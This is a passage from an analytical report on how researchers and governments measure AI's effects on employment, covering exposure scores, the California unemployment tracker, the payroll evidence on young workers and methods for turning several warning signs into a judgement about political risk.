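Official statistics rarely record why a job disappeared, so most of the monitors rely on AI exposure instead. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper led by researchers at OpenAI. They started with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in about 800 occupations. Human and AI judges gave a task a score of 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. They gave it 0.5 if the model would also need extra software, and 0 otherwise. In its simplest form, an occupation's score is the average for its tasks:

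*Exposure = (number of tasks scored 1 + 0.5 × number of tasks scored 0.5) / number of tasks*

Suppose a clerk has ten tasks that each take the same amount of time. If four score 1, two score 0.5 and four score 0, the clerk's exposure is 0.5.

That is an estimate of what AI could do. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, published a measure of what the company's AI model, Claude, already does. They count a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it at work often enough to show up in the company's records. A task Claude does alone counts in full, and one it helps a person do counts as half. If Claude did one of the clerk's ten tasks alone and helped with two others, the clerk's *observed exposure* would be only 0.2.

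Real occupations show a similar gap. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of the work, but Claude covered only 33 per cent. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75 per cent. About 30 per cent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had zero observed exposure.

Neither score can forecast job losses, because neither shows how employers will respond. If an accountant can finish a tax return in half the time, her exposure is the same whether her firm employs half as many accountants or cuts its prices and takes on twice as many clients. Massenkoff and McCrory mention an earlier attempt to predict which American jobs would move overseas. It classed about a quarter of them as vulnerable, but ten years later employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily.

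In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) at Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, report that policy research still uses the 2023 scores without the warnings that came with them. The scores reflect what a language model could do in early 2023. They also assume that work everywhere resembles the American jobs in O\*NET, and that a job is just a list of separate tasks. Such a list leaves out much of the judgement and trust that a job requires, as well as the order in which people do the tasks. AI may be able to take over five consecutive tasks but be of little use for the same five scattered through the day.

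The scores also depend on which AI system assigns them. In one test that Lund and colleagues review, researchers had three newer models apply the 2023 instructions, and the average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Most monitors compare the highest-ranked occupations with the lowest, so a general rise in scores would not affect their results much. But the models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that combine mental and physical work, and some of these occupations could move between groups.

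Other research in the review found that ten years of exposure measures agreed only weakly with each other, and that none predicted unemployment risk well alone. A combination of five explained about 30 per cent of the variation in that risk between occupations. Exposure is also a poor guide to who would suffer most. People in highly exposed jobs tend to have more savings and transferable skills, so many could cope with losing a job better than less exposed workers.

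### Unemployment claims in California

In June 2026 California launched the first American state tracker of unemployment claims by AI exposure. The state's employment department supplies the records, and the California Policy Lab, a research centre at the University of California, analyses them. People who apply for unemployment insurance choose their previous occupation from a list. The researchers match each occupation to an exposure score and class the top quarter as highly exposed, once using the 2023 scores and once using a measure of how people use Claude.

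*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in claims from occupations exposed to AI up to May 2026. These occupations accounted for 30.3 per cent of claims in 2023 to 2025, compared with 27.8 per cent in 2017 to 2019, and the study found no statistically significant increase in their share. The October 2026 update of the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) put claims from highly exposed occupations at about 49,800 a month, based on the 2023 exposure scores, a fall of 1.3 per cent.

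Some groups did worse than the state as a whole. Monthly unemployment claims from people with a bachelor's degree in jobs highly exposed to AI rose from about 13,000 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed occupations also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technology companies were laying off people they had hired during the pandemic, which probably explains much of the early peak. In the Bay Area, claimants' average exposure had started rising several months before ChatGPT's release. Hyman and colleagues find it harder to explain without AI why claims stayed high into 2026, but they do not rule out other causes.

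They also tested whether the tracker could detect layoffs that employers had publicly attributed to AI. They chose six large employers that had made such layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025, and took the planned dates from legally required notices. Claims from these employers had been about 100 a week but rose sharply in the week of the layoffs, especially among workers in highly exposed jobs. After allowing for normal turnover, the researchers estimate that 58 per cent of the affected workers filed claims within ten weeks.

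The test shows that a mass layoff appears quickly in the claims data. But the researchers already knew which employers to look at and when, and a software company that dismissed programmers because it had lost a big customer would produce a similar spike. Gradual job losses would also be hard to detect with the tracker, because several hundred extra claims a month would be no larger than the monthly changes that the California Policy Lab treats as ordinary fluctuation.

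Officials can get even the direction of change wrong if they read only the unadjusted figures. In September 2026 the lab announced a modest increase in seasonally adjusted claims from highly exposed occupations. The figures printed below the announcement weren't seasonally adjusted, and they showed a fall of 4.4 per cent on one exposure measure and 9.1 per cent on the other.

The tracker covers young people particularly badly. Many have not worked long enough to qualify for unemployment insurance, and the lab leaves people aged 16 to 25 off its age chart because their numbers are too erratic. The tracker also can't count jobs that firms never create.

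### Unemployment in a national survey

Massenkoff and McCrory looked for the same kind of damage in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They compared unemployment rates for the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30 per cent with none. The gap between the two groups had widened slightly since ChatGPT's release, but by too little to distinguish from zero.

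They also estimated that the smallest effect they could detect is a rise in unemployment of about one percentage point in the exposed group relative to the unexposed one. They would therefore notice a recession for office workers that doubled unemployment in the exposed group from 3 to 6 per cent, but they could miss a loss of work affecting one in every 200 of those workers. They would also miss any damage that AI did equally to both groups, for example by reducing what all workers can afford to spend.

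Unemployment had not risen among young workers in exposed occupations, but the survey doesn't record an occupation for many people who have never had a job. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. The monthly rate stayed at about 2 per cent for unexposed occupations but fell by about half a percentage point for the most exposed ones. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the rate of entry into exposed jobs was 14 per cent lower than in 2022. They found no such fall among workers over 25.

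This result was barely statistically significant, and it's a weak basis for a warning. These young people may have stayed in their old jobs, gone back to university or found work elsewhere, and surveys often record job changes inaccurately. Anthropic corrected the chart of these results in March, according to TechInformed, because the two groups' labels were swapped.

The Budget Lab at Yale University uses the same survey to track how American workers are spread across occupations, and updates its figures monthly. Any major restructuring of the economy should change that distribution. Massenkoff and McCrory describe the changes the lab had found by late 2025 as unremarkable, and Hyman and colleagues report that it found no significant trend in AI exposure among the unemployed. However, a measure of the occupational mix would not detect employers replacing junior hires with retained experienced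 staff if the number of workers in each occupation stayed the same.

### The payrolls of young workers

The strongest evidence of a change in junior hiring comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use data from ADP, an American payroll company. They follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms, and divide occupations into five groups by their 2023 AI exposure scores.

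They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young people in each set of occupations at the start, there were 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the others at the end:

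*1 − 89 / 110 = 0.19*

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace. The same calculation gave 15 per cent for July 2025, so the gap has widened. News reports from 2025 often quoted 13 or 16 per cent, but those figures came from a more complicated method that allowed for events at individual firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now put less emphasis on that method because its results depend more on how they set it up.

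The gap came from hiring. Since 2022, young people have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* proposes this order of events, with hiring freezes coming before layoffs. Basic pay has hardly diverged between exposed and unexposed jobs, but the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

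How people use AI seems to matter too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where Claude mostly does tasks for people from those where it mostly helps people do them. Young people's employment fell in occupations with a lot of automation, by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation increase in automation. Greater use of Claude as a helper was not associated with lower employment for young people, and was associated with slightly higher employment for people over 40. One possible reason is that AI can replace textbook knowledge, which new graduates have, more easily than knowledge gained from experience.

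It is unclear how far these results apply to the whole country. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it leaves out new companies because it follows a fixed set of firms. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a much larger official survey, it was only 2 points, which could be due to chance. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. They also cite Census Bureau research on administrative records that found broadly similar patterns by age and industry.

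### Danish firms that adopted AI

Exposure scores only indicate where firms might use AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard instead used Danish administrative records to study firms that had adopted it. Hyman and colleagues summarise Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 result as no significant change in employment patterns at those firms.

Studying adoption comes closer to showing what AI itself does, but it has other problems. As with robots, firms that are already growing may be more likely to adopt AI, which could hide any jobs lost. Comparing adopters with other firms could also miss the effects on firms that freeze hiring in expectation of AI or lose business to a rival already using it. Humlum and Vestergaard also used the American exposure scores to choose which occupations to study, which, as Lund and colleagues point out, limited them to occupations with a clear match between the American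 and international classifications. Humlum and Vestergaard's findings also predate the latest AI systems.

### Why careful studies disagree

The choice of comparison group causes much of the disagreement. Graduates hold most of the jobs exposed to AI. In the ADP data, they make up no more than 35 per cent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so comparing the most and least exposed jobs largely means comparing office work with manual work. The two can diverge for many reasons other than AI.

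Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of those reasons. The table gives their estimates of how much less young people's employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. These are differences in percentage points at firms with records going back to 2018, so they don't exactly match the 19 per cent figure. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

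| What the comparison allows for | Gap for ages 22 to 25 | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15 points | 6 to 24 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9 points | −1 to 20 |
| All three | 8 points | −3 to 19 |

Controlling for education halves the gap and makes it hard to distinguish from zero. Young graduates may be struggling for another reason, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right. But a gap also appears in occupations with few graduates, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

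Interest rates may also have contributed to the gap, because they began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Accounting for them makes little difference to the results in the table, and the gap continued to widen after rates levelled off and started to fall. However, the adjustment in the table may understate how the 2022 increases affected software companies and other employers of office workers, because it measures sensitivity to interest rates from events before 2020, which mostly affected industries that produce goods.

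The most serious rival explanation is remote work. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they analysed AI exposure alone, an increase of two standard deviations was associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. The result was about the same when they analysed suitability for remote work alone. When they included both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

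Remote work could reduce junior hiring because new staff learn by watching colleagues and asking questions, which is harder through a screen. Federal Reserve economists have found that remote work could account for as much as 64 per cent of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic (reported in Fortune, 2026). That research covers all young people, though, so AI could still have affected those in the jobs most exposed to it.

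When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the ADP payrolls as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. The results may conflict because Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and identify junior staff by role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls and identify them by age. A 24-year-old team leader, for example, would count as junior only in the payroll study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found slower growth for young people in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which suggests that remote work is not the only cause.

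*Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the economics newsletter Forked Lightning, dates the start of the relative decline in junior hiring to early 2022, several months before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused the early part of it. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI boomed early in the pandemic, rising about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. It has since fallen about 30 points. About 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, but the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, which is hard to explain as a return to normal.

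Studies of all workers can easily miss a change that affects one age group. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and at the start just over half of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11 per cent fall in employment among that half removes about 0.6 per cent of all jobs in the sample, which is barely visible when total employment is growing by 6 per cent. The results from California, Yale and Stanford are therefore compatible, because unemployment among all exposed workers can stay flat while fewer young people enter exposed jobs.

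Payrolls, a household survey and online profiles all suggest that it has become harder for young people to get certain office jobs, but the cause is less clear. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports similar findings by other researchers in the United States and Britain. AI is a plausible cause, especially of the continued decline since 2024. But remote work may account for much of it, and the two may be connected, because firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI. The cause matters for policy because bringing junior staff into the office more often and training them better could help if remote work is to blame, but would not help much if AI had taken over the tasks juniors used to do.

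### Brussels and the missing usage data

Europe has less up-to-date evidence than the United States. In June 2026 the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, asked economists, civil servants and civil society groups which measures mattered most. An October 2026 article in the online magazine Social Europe lists the four that came out on top:

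- changes in job vacancies for junior staff;
- exposure to AI and adoption of it in different occupations;
- changes in the structure of firms that are due to AI;
- the labour share of GDP.

This ranking reflects the participants' judgement, and nobody has yet tested whether these measures give early warning. Junior vacancies are the most immediately useful, since they can be counted every month and the best evidence of strain so far is in junior hiring. But the counts may mislead, because AI makes job advertisements easy to write and some employers may post ones they have little intention of filling. The labour share changes slowly and for many reasons. Measuring changes in firms "due to AI" would first require establishing that AI was the cause, which the American studies have struggled to do.

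The European Commission has committed to setting up an expert group on AI and the labour market, which would prepare long-term scenarios and look for better tools for monitoring and early warning. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, already combines figures on employment and online vacancies, but some of its dashboards still show data from 2024, and it doesn't check its exposure-based forecasts against what has happened to jobs. The Social Europe article calls for an EU equivalent of the United Kingdom's AI Economics Institute, which would be based in the Commission's employment department and have dashboards that update automatically.

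A new institute would still lack the most useful data, because AI companies hold the best records of what people use AI for. Researchers can survey businesses, but managers may not know what their staff do with AI, or may exaggerate it to impress investors. The article argues that AI companies benefit from the belief that AI at work is inevitable, and that they already shape the debate by hiring well-known economists and publishing forecasts. It proposes a law giving researchers continuous access to usage data, possibly modelled on the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

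Much of the public evidence already depends on data that one company, Anthropic, chooses to publish. The California tracker, the Stanford study, and Massenkoff and McCrory all use this data to measure how people use AI at work. Users of Anthropic's model, Claude, are disproportionately in technology jobs, so the data are less informative about, for example, a hospital's billing department that uses another company's model. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the data, and its economists reported results that give little support to warnings of mass unemployment. But it could stop publishing at any time or change how it classifies conversations, and no government would have a substitute ready.

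### Little on taxes, trust or power

Nearly all these measures concern work, so they are most relevant to the first way AI could weaken political institutions, in which people who lose their jobs or prospects turn to radical parties or stop voting. Even there, they cover only the economic effects. They can show that fewer graduates are finding office jobs in Munich or San Francisco, but not whether those graduates have lost faith in elections.

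Only one of the four measures chosen in Brussels, the labour share, has much to do with the tax base, and it doesn't show how much a government collects. Most tax authorities already know how much they receive from wages and from profits, and could publish both figures together every few months. California's claims data show how many people need support, but not how long the state could afford to pay them.

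Researchers could also track trust fairly easily by adding AI exposure scores to each new round of the European Social Survey, which Anelli's team used in the robot studies. But the survey takes place only every two years, so a sharp change could go unnoticed for some time.

Political power is the hardest to measure, and none of the monitors described here covers it. A government could at least record how many of its essential services depend on the same AI supplier and how long replacing that supplier would take. It would be harder to tell whether ministers had begun to give workers less attention because the economy needed them less. Fewer strikes might be a sign of this, for example, but strikes also become rarer when workers are content.

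## How can separate signs be turned into a judgement about where a society is heading?

A government with good figures on junior hiring, tax revenue and trust would still have to decide what they mean together. It could use any of four methods:

| Method | What analysts do | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Composite index | Combine several measures into one number | A score to follow over time and compare between countries |
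| Stress test | Model what would happen if AI spread very fast | Conditions under which damage would grow, and signs to watch |
| Causal map | Ask experts what leads to what | A short list of early signs that affect many other things |
| Signs of lost resilience | Look for slower recovery from shocks | A hint that a system is becoming less stable |

None of these methods can yet reliably estimate the probability that a rich democracy will break down. Causal maps and stress tests are currently the most useful because they help a government choose what to measure and explain why it matters.

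### When signs overlap

Several warning signs are better evidence than one only if they carry separate information. The warning system in the earlier example had a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, so its warnings were four times as common before a breakdown as at other times. If signs are independent, each one multiplies the odds by its own ratio:

*New odds = old odds × (hit rate / false alarm rate)*

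Suppose the base rate of breakdown is 1 per cent, and a certain kind of sign is four times as likely to appear before a breakdown as otherwise. One such sign raises the chance of breakdown to about 4 per cent, and three independent ones raise it to about 39 per cent. If all three measure the same fact, the chance stays at about 4 per cent.

Real signs are usually only partly independent of each other. Most of the American job monitors rely on the 2023 exposure scores, Anthropic's usage data or both, so a flaw in either could distort several monitors at once. A fall in tax revenue would add more to the evidence than another study of junior hiring, because it comes from different records. Even so, an ordinary recession could reduce both tax revenue and junior hiring.

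### Choosing the weights of an index

A composite index turns each measure into a score on a common scale and then combines the scores. The result depends heavily on how much weight each score gets. In this illustrative comparison of two countries, 0 means no strain and 1 means severe strain:

| | Labour strain | Fiscal strain | Loss of trust | Index with equal weights | Index with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
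|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Country B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Country B looks worse when the three measures have equal weight. Country A looks worse if labour strain gets more than about 41 per cent of the weight and the other two measures split the rest equally.

Ideally, researchers would estimate a weight for each sign from past breakdowns, but rich democracies have had too few. Equal weights still depend on judgement, because somebody has to decide what level of each sign counts as a score of 1. If they set that level at 10 per cent for unemployment instead of 20, the same unemployment rate adds twice as much to the index.

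An index is more reliable for following one country over time. If all three scores rise, the index rises whatever the weights. If they move in different directions, analysts can publish the separate scores and state which weights would change the conclusion.

Multiplying the scores, as Turchin does in his political stress index, would give a low combined score to a country with severe labour strain but almost no fiscal strain, even if the labour strain alone were dangerous.

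### The Human Utility Factor

Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes an index designed specifically for automation. An independent researcher, he examined 32 frameworks for governing AI and found that none sets an enforceable numerical limit on damage to the economy as a whole. His index, published in July 2026, multiplies three components:

*Human Utility Factor = agency × wellbeing × economic stability*

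- **Agency** falls when fewer people have access to work, when pay drops below a living wage, or when workers gain no useful time from the hours that automation saves.
- **Wellbeing** compares people's time for family and rest with what they had before automation.
- **Economic stability** combines output per person, income inequality and employment.

Kandasamy treats a total of 1.0 as the minimum acceptable level of welfare. In his middle case, loosely based on Canada, automation takes over 20 hours of a 40-hour working week, and 70 per cent of the freed time goes to family and rest. If people divide that time equally between the two, his formulas give roughly:

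*0.72 × 1.94 × 0.98 ≈ 1.4*

The same country would score 0.90 without automation, so automation raises its score by about half. Yet the formulas imply that each employed person's real wage falls by 28 per cent. The extra free time easily outweighs the lost pay in the score, even though Kandasamy argues that multiplying the components stops a strong one from compensating for a weak one. Multiplication does this only when a component falls close to zero.

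Kandasamy's simulations exposed the same weakness. In a case based on the United States, software agents learned by trial and error to increase the index. Automation rose to between 30 and 40 hours a week and wages fell below the living wage, but the index reached 1.4 to 1.7. He concludes that regulators should not rely on the index alone and should separately enforce a minimum level of redistribution.

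By redistribution he means, in the formulas, the share of freed time that goes to family and rest. He gives this threshold, below which any amount of automation is harmful:

*Minimum share = 1 − φ(1 − G) / (κδ + φ(1 − G))*

Here φ is the productivity gain from full automation, and G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all the income). The term κ is the sensitivity of inequality to automation, and δ is the rate at which owners of capital capture the gains. With Kandasamy's values for the United States (φ = 0.066, G = 0.41, κ = 0.02 and δ = 0.6), the minimum share is about 0.24. But he reports a threshold of about 0.42 from his simulations, which may use other values.

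The formula is also doubtful. At the threshold, the first hour of automation should neither raise nor lower the index. Its effect on the index depends partly on how quickly wellbeing improves as people gain free time. Kandasamy leaves wellbeing out because it equals 1 before automation begins, but its starting level does not show how fast it will rise. The threshold is about 0.20 when calculated from the full index, using his published values and an equal split of the freed time. A country with a share of 0.3 would pass or fail depending on which calculation its regulator used.

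The minimum score of 1.0 is also hard to use. Without automation, the index depends only on employment coverage, which Kandasamy sets at 95 per cent. The country then scores 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, which is below the minimum before AI has had any effect.

Redistribution would also be hard to measure. Kandasamy suggests using two indicators, spending on employment programmes and the share of workers covered by collective bargaining. Neither measures what happens to an hour that AI saves. For example, a firm might use that hour to give a clerk more work, even in a country with generous retraining.

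Kandasamy discloses his formulas and parameters, so readers can find these problems. The index might still help officials discuss trade-offs between pay, time and inequality. But it measures welfare rather than the condition of political institutions, and it isn't ready to be used for setting legal limits on automation.

The same researcher has also developed a simpler index for annual monitoring. Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, starts with GDP per person, reduces it to allow for inequality, divides it by consumer prices and compares the result with 2010:

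*GAGI = [(1 − G) × real GDP per person / consumer prices] / the same calculation for 2010*

In all seven G7 countries, the gap between this index and ordinary GDP per person widened after 2022. Kandasamy acknowledges that this does not show AI was responsible. The formula also makes such a gap likely whenever prices rise quickly, because it adjusts real GDP for inflation a second time. If all prices rose by 20 per cent while real output and inequality stayed the same, the index would fall from 1 to 0.83. Kandasamy defends the second adjustment by saying that households buy different things from those a country produces, but the index would fall in this example even though the prices of both rose equally.

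### Chen's stress test

Bank regulators use stress tests to check whether a bank could survive a severe recession, without predicting that one will happen. Chen takes a similar approach to rapid AI adoption in a model published in March 2026, which he describes as a stress test and not a forecast.

The model follows the labour share. In words, it works like this:

*Change in labour share = gain from new human tasks − loss to AI − further loss caused by weaker demand*

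The last term creates a feedback loop. Workers who lose income spend less, so firms earn less and look for more costs to cut, which leads them to replace more workers. Chen calculates consumption from the labour share, *s*, and the fraction of labour income that people spend, *c*:

*Consumption / output = c × s + (1 − c) × (1 − s)*

Chen sets *c* at 0.85, which means that people spend 85 per cent of income from work and 15 per cent of income from capital. If the labour share falls from 56 to 46 per cent, consumption falls from 54 to 47 per cent of output. Chen acknowledges that in other research, people spend 30 to 40 per cent of capital income. At 35 per cent, consumption would fall by 5 points instead of 7. His choice therefore makes the feedback stronger than the evidence suggests.

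There are three regimes, depending on how the gains and losses compare:

- **Reinstatement dominates.** New tasks for people largely replace those they lose, and the labour share stays stable or declines slowly.
- **Displacement limits itself.** AI removes work faster than new tasks appear, but each round of lost demand causes a smaller round of job losses, until the labour share settles at a lower level.
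- **Displacement accelerates.** Each round causes a larger one, and the labour share keeps falling unless the government intervenes.

The size of the feedback determines whether losses level off. For illustration, if losing 1 point of the labour share causes a further loss of half a point, then a quarter, and so on, the total loss is 2 points. If each point lost causes the loss of another whole point, the losses continue until something else stops them.

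Chen simulated AI capability growing by 5, 20 or 40 per cent a year. At 5 per cent, the economy adjusts gradually. At 20 per cent, without new policies, consumption falls by 5 to 12 per cent over ten years. At 40 per cent, it falls by 15 to 30 per cent. By comparison, consumption fell by 5 per cent in the American recession of 2007 to 2009.

Chen set the rate of new task creation so that it would roughly balance displacement at 5 per cent growth and fall behind at 20 per cent. The boundary between a manageable transition and a crisis therefore comes largely from his own assumption, so these results don't show where the real danger begins. The formal proof of the threshold is also unreliable as printed, because its formula implies that faster displacement makes the economy more stable, which contradicts the text. This may only be a misprint, but the threshold is not established until someone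 corrects the formula.

Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with different combinations of assumptions. In the typical run, new tasks absorbed the displacement, but about 14 per cent of the runs produced a shortfall in demand of more than 30 per cent. That percentage depends on which combinations Chen considered possible and how often he included each one, so it shouldn't be read as the probability of a crisis.

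The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.7 to 1.6 per cent to GDP over a decade. Chen's model gives similarly modest effects if adoption is gradual, the demand feedback is weak, and job losses do not fall heavily on the people who spend most. To expect a crisis, someone would have to believe the opposite of all three. Falling prices could also prevent a crisis, because workers whose pay stays flat could buy more. For this to happen, competition would have to force firms to pass on their savings from AI, and AI would have to reduce the cost of things like housing and health care, which take up much of a family's budget.

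### What a stress test gives analysts to watch

Chen derives eleven indicators from the model and, for each one, states a condition that would count against his prediction. Some track the pressure, such as AI capability and its use by businesses. Others track damage, including wages in exposed jobs, revenue at software companies and defaults on loans. He also includes falling prices and new kinds of work, which would make a crisis less likely. This is useful because a list of only bad signs would make almost any economy seem to be in trouble.

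In the model, output, productivity and profits could all grow while spending weakened, because more of the income would go to people who spend little of it. Chen calls this "Ghost GDP". A finance ministry that watched only growth might wrongly conclude that the transition was going well.

Spending by well-paid households would be more revealing. The top fifth of American households account for between 47 and 65 per cent of consumer spending, depending on the survey, and many of them work in jobs exposed to AI. They also have large mortgages. Chen gives the example of a reliable borrower whose income is 50 per cent higher than their debt payments. The estimated chance of default is about 2 per cent a year, but rises to 18 per cent if the borrower permanently loses a fifth of their income, and to 40 per cent if they lose 30 per cent.

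Mortgage arrears among such borrowers in San Francisco or Seattle could therefore be an early sign of strain. But the income losses would threaten the banking system only if they lasted, affected many borrowers at once, and left them unable to renegotiate their loans. Falling house prices in one city might have a purely local cause.

Another of Chen's indicators, the velocity of money, is less promising. Velocity is GDP divided by the money supply, a measure of how often money changes hands, and the model predicts that it will fall with the labour share. In the United States it fell from 2.19 in 1997 to 1.41 in 2025. But the decline began 25 years before ChatGPT, and central banks can also lower velocity by creating money faster than the economy grows.

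*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses a separate model to explain why firms might continue automating even if they could see the damage coming. In the model, a firm that automates keeps all of its cost savings but suffers only part of the lost demand, because its former workers also bought from its rivals. In an illustrative industry of ten firms, each firm that automates saves 10, and its workers' lost wages reduce the industry's sales by 30, or 3 per firm. Any one firm therefore gains 7 by automating, whatever the others do. But if all ten automate, each saves 10 and loses 30, which leaves it 20 worse off.

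A voluntary agreement to hold back would not last in this model, because every firm would do better by breaking it. This fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of a structural risk. It also means officials should not be reassured by surveys in which managers recognise the danger.

Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues (2024), in *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand*, looked for a threshold in the amount of capital, including AI, for each unit of labour. In the Australian data they used, this ratio had grown by an average of 1.8 per cent a year. When they raised the growth rate to 7 per cent, the projected number of people who were unemployed or wanted more hours by mid-2050 was roughly double that under the ordinary trend, and people's ability to buy goods and services was about 21 per cent lower.

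The researchers suggest monitoring the ratio as a warning sign. But their threshold depends on how quickly new jobs appear, so the same ratio could be safe in one country and dangerous in another. When they set the growth rate at 11 per cent, job creation had to rise almost elevenfold to prevent a loss of purchasing power over 20 years. A government would therefore need to track job creation as well as the ratio, and distinguish investment in AI from investment in ordinary machinery.

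These models support one another less than they seem to, because all three can produce a downward spiral through the same link from lost wages to weaker demand. They also cover only the economy. To assess political vulnerability, a finance ministry would have to work out how a falling labour share would affect its tax revenue, and whether it could still pay for benefits, courts and police.

### Maps of causes

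Experts can help identify important signs even when there is too little data for a model. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a way to do this for AI progress. The name comes from the canaries that miners used to detect dangerous air.

In their method, experts first suggest milestones that AI might reach, then work together on a diagram showing which milestones depend on others. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), an earlier version of the work, describes the canaries as milestones that "underpin several others". If many routes to a very capable AI system pass through one ability, the arrival of that ability is a better warning than progress on a single route.

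Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with progress towards high-level machine intelligence and with harmful effects of language models. It could be adapted to detect political breakdown, though they did not design it for that. Economists could start a map with a fall in junior hiring and draw arrows from it to support for radical parties, lower turnout among young people and lower revenue from income tax. Tax officials might add an arrow from lower revenue to slower public services, and political scientists might add one from slower services to distrust. Junior hiring and tax revenue would be good candidates for canaries, because several possible paths to breakdown pass through them.

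The adaptation would have to allow for conditions that can reverse. An AI system usually keeps an ability once it has acquired it, but hiring and trust can recover. The experts would therefore have to choose a level and a duration for each sign, such as junior hiring staying 15 per cent below trend for a year. They would also have to account for feedback loops. Poor services may make people less willing to pay tax, which makes services worse, so it can be hard to say which condition depends on the other.

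Each arrow should include an estimate of the delay and a note on the evidence. Without that note, the link from robots to radical voting, which researchers have measured, would look as well supported as the link from concentrated AI ownership to weaker courts, which is still conjecture. The experts should also draw arrows for things that reduce risk, such as new jobs or a successful tax reform.

Experts who read the same research and newspapers may agree on a mistaken map. Two groups could work separately and compare their results before discussing them. Cremer and Whittlestone also argue that people affected by AI should have a say in how societies govern it, and that early warnings could give them time to influence it. These people could also improve the map, since a recruiter or a recent graduate might know about a hiring freeze long before it shows up in a government survey.

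A causal map helps a government decide which few measures need better data and makes the explanation that connects them easier to challenge, though it can't give the chance of breakdown.

### Slower recovery from shocks

Scientists who study lakes, climates and other complex systems have looked for a more general warning sign. Near some tipping points, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which they call *critical slowing down*. Similarly, if a bowl becomes shallower, a nudged ball takes longer to roll back to the bottom, even though it hasn't yet rolled out. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) brought this work together.

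A simple model, called a first-order autoregression, makes the idea measurable:

*Next year's distance from normal = a × this year's distance + a new shock*

The number *a* measures persistence. When it is between 0 and 1, the system returns to normal after a shock, but more slowly the closer *a* is to 1. If a shock raises a region's unemployment by 10 points, 0.3 points of that rise remain after five years when *a* is 0.5, and 5.9 points remain when *a* is 0.9.

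Slow recovery also makes the measure vary more, because new shocks arrive before the effects of old ones have disappeared:

*Variance = variance of the shocks / (1 − a²)*

Raising persistence from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the variance from 1.33 to 5.26 times the variance of the shocks. Analysts look for a rise in both, because greater variance alone might mean only that the shocks have become larger.

Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings challenged the usual evidence for early warning signs in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012). Researchers often choose a system that has collapsed and then search the earlier data for warnings. Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that were not approaching a tipping point but sometimes collapsed by chance. When they selected only the populations that collapsed, they often still found the supposed warning signs. A run of bad luck can look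 like slow recovery, and such runs are more common among populations selected because they collapsed. A sign that is common before known collapses may therefore be a poor predictor of collapse.

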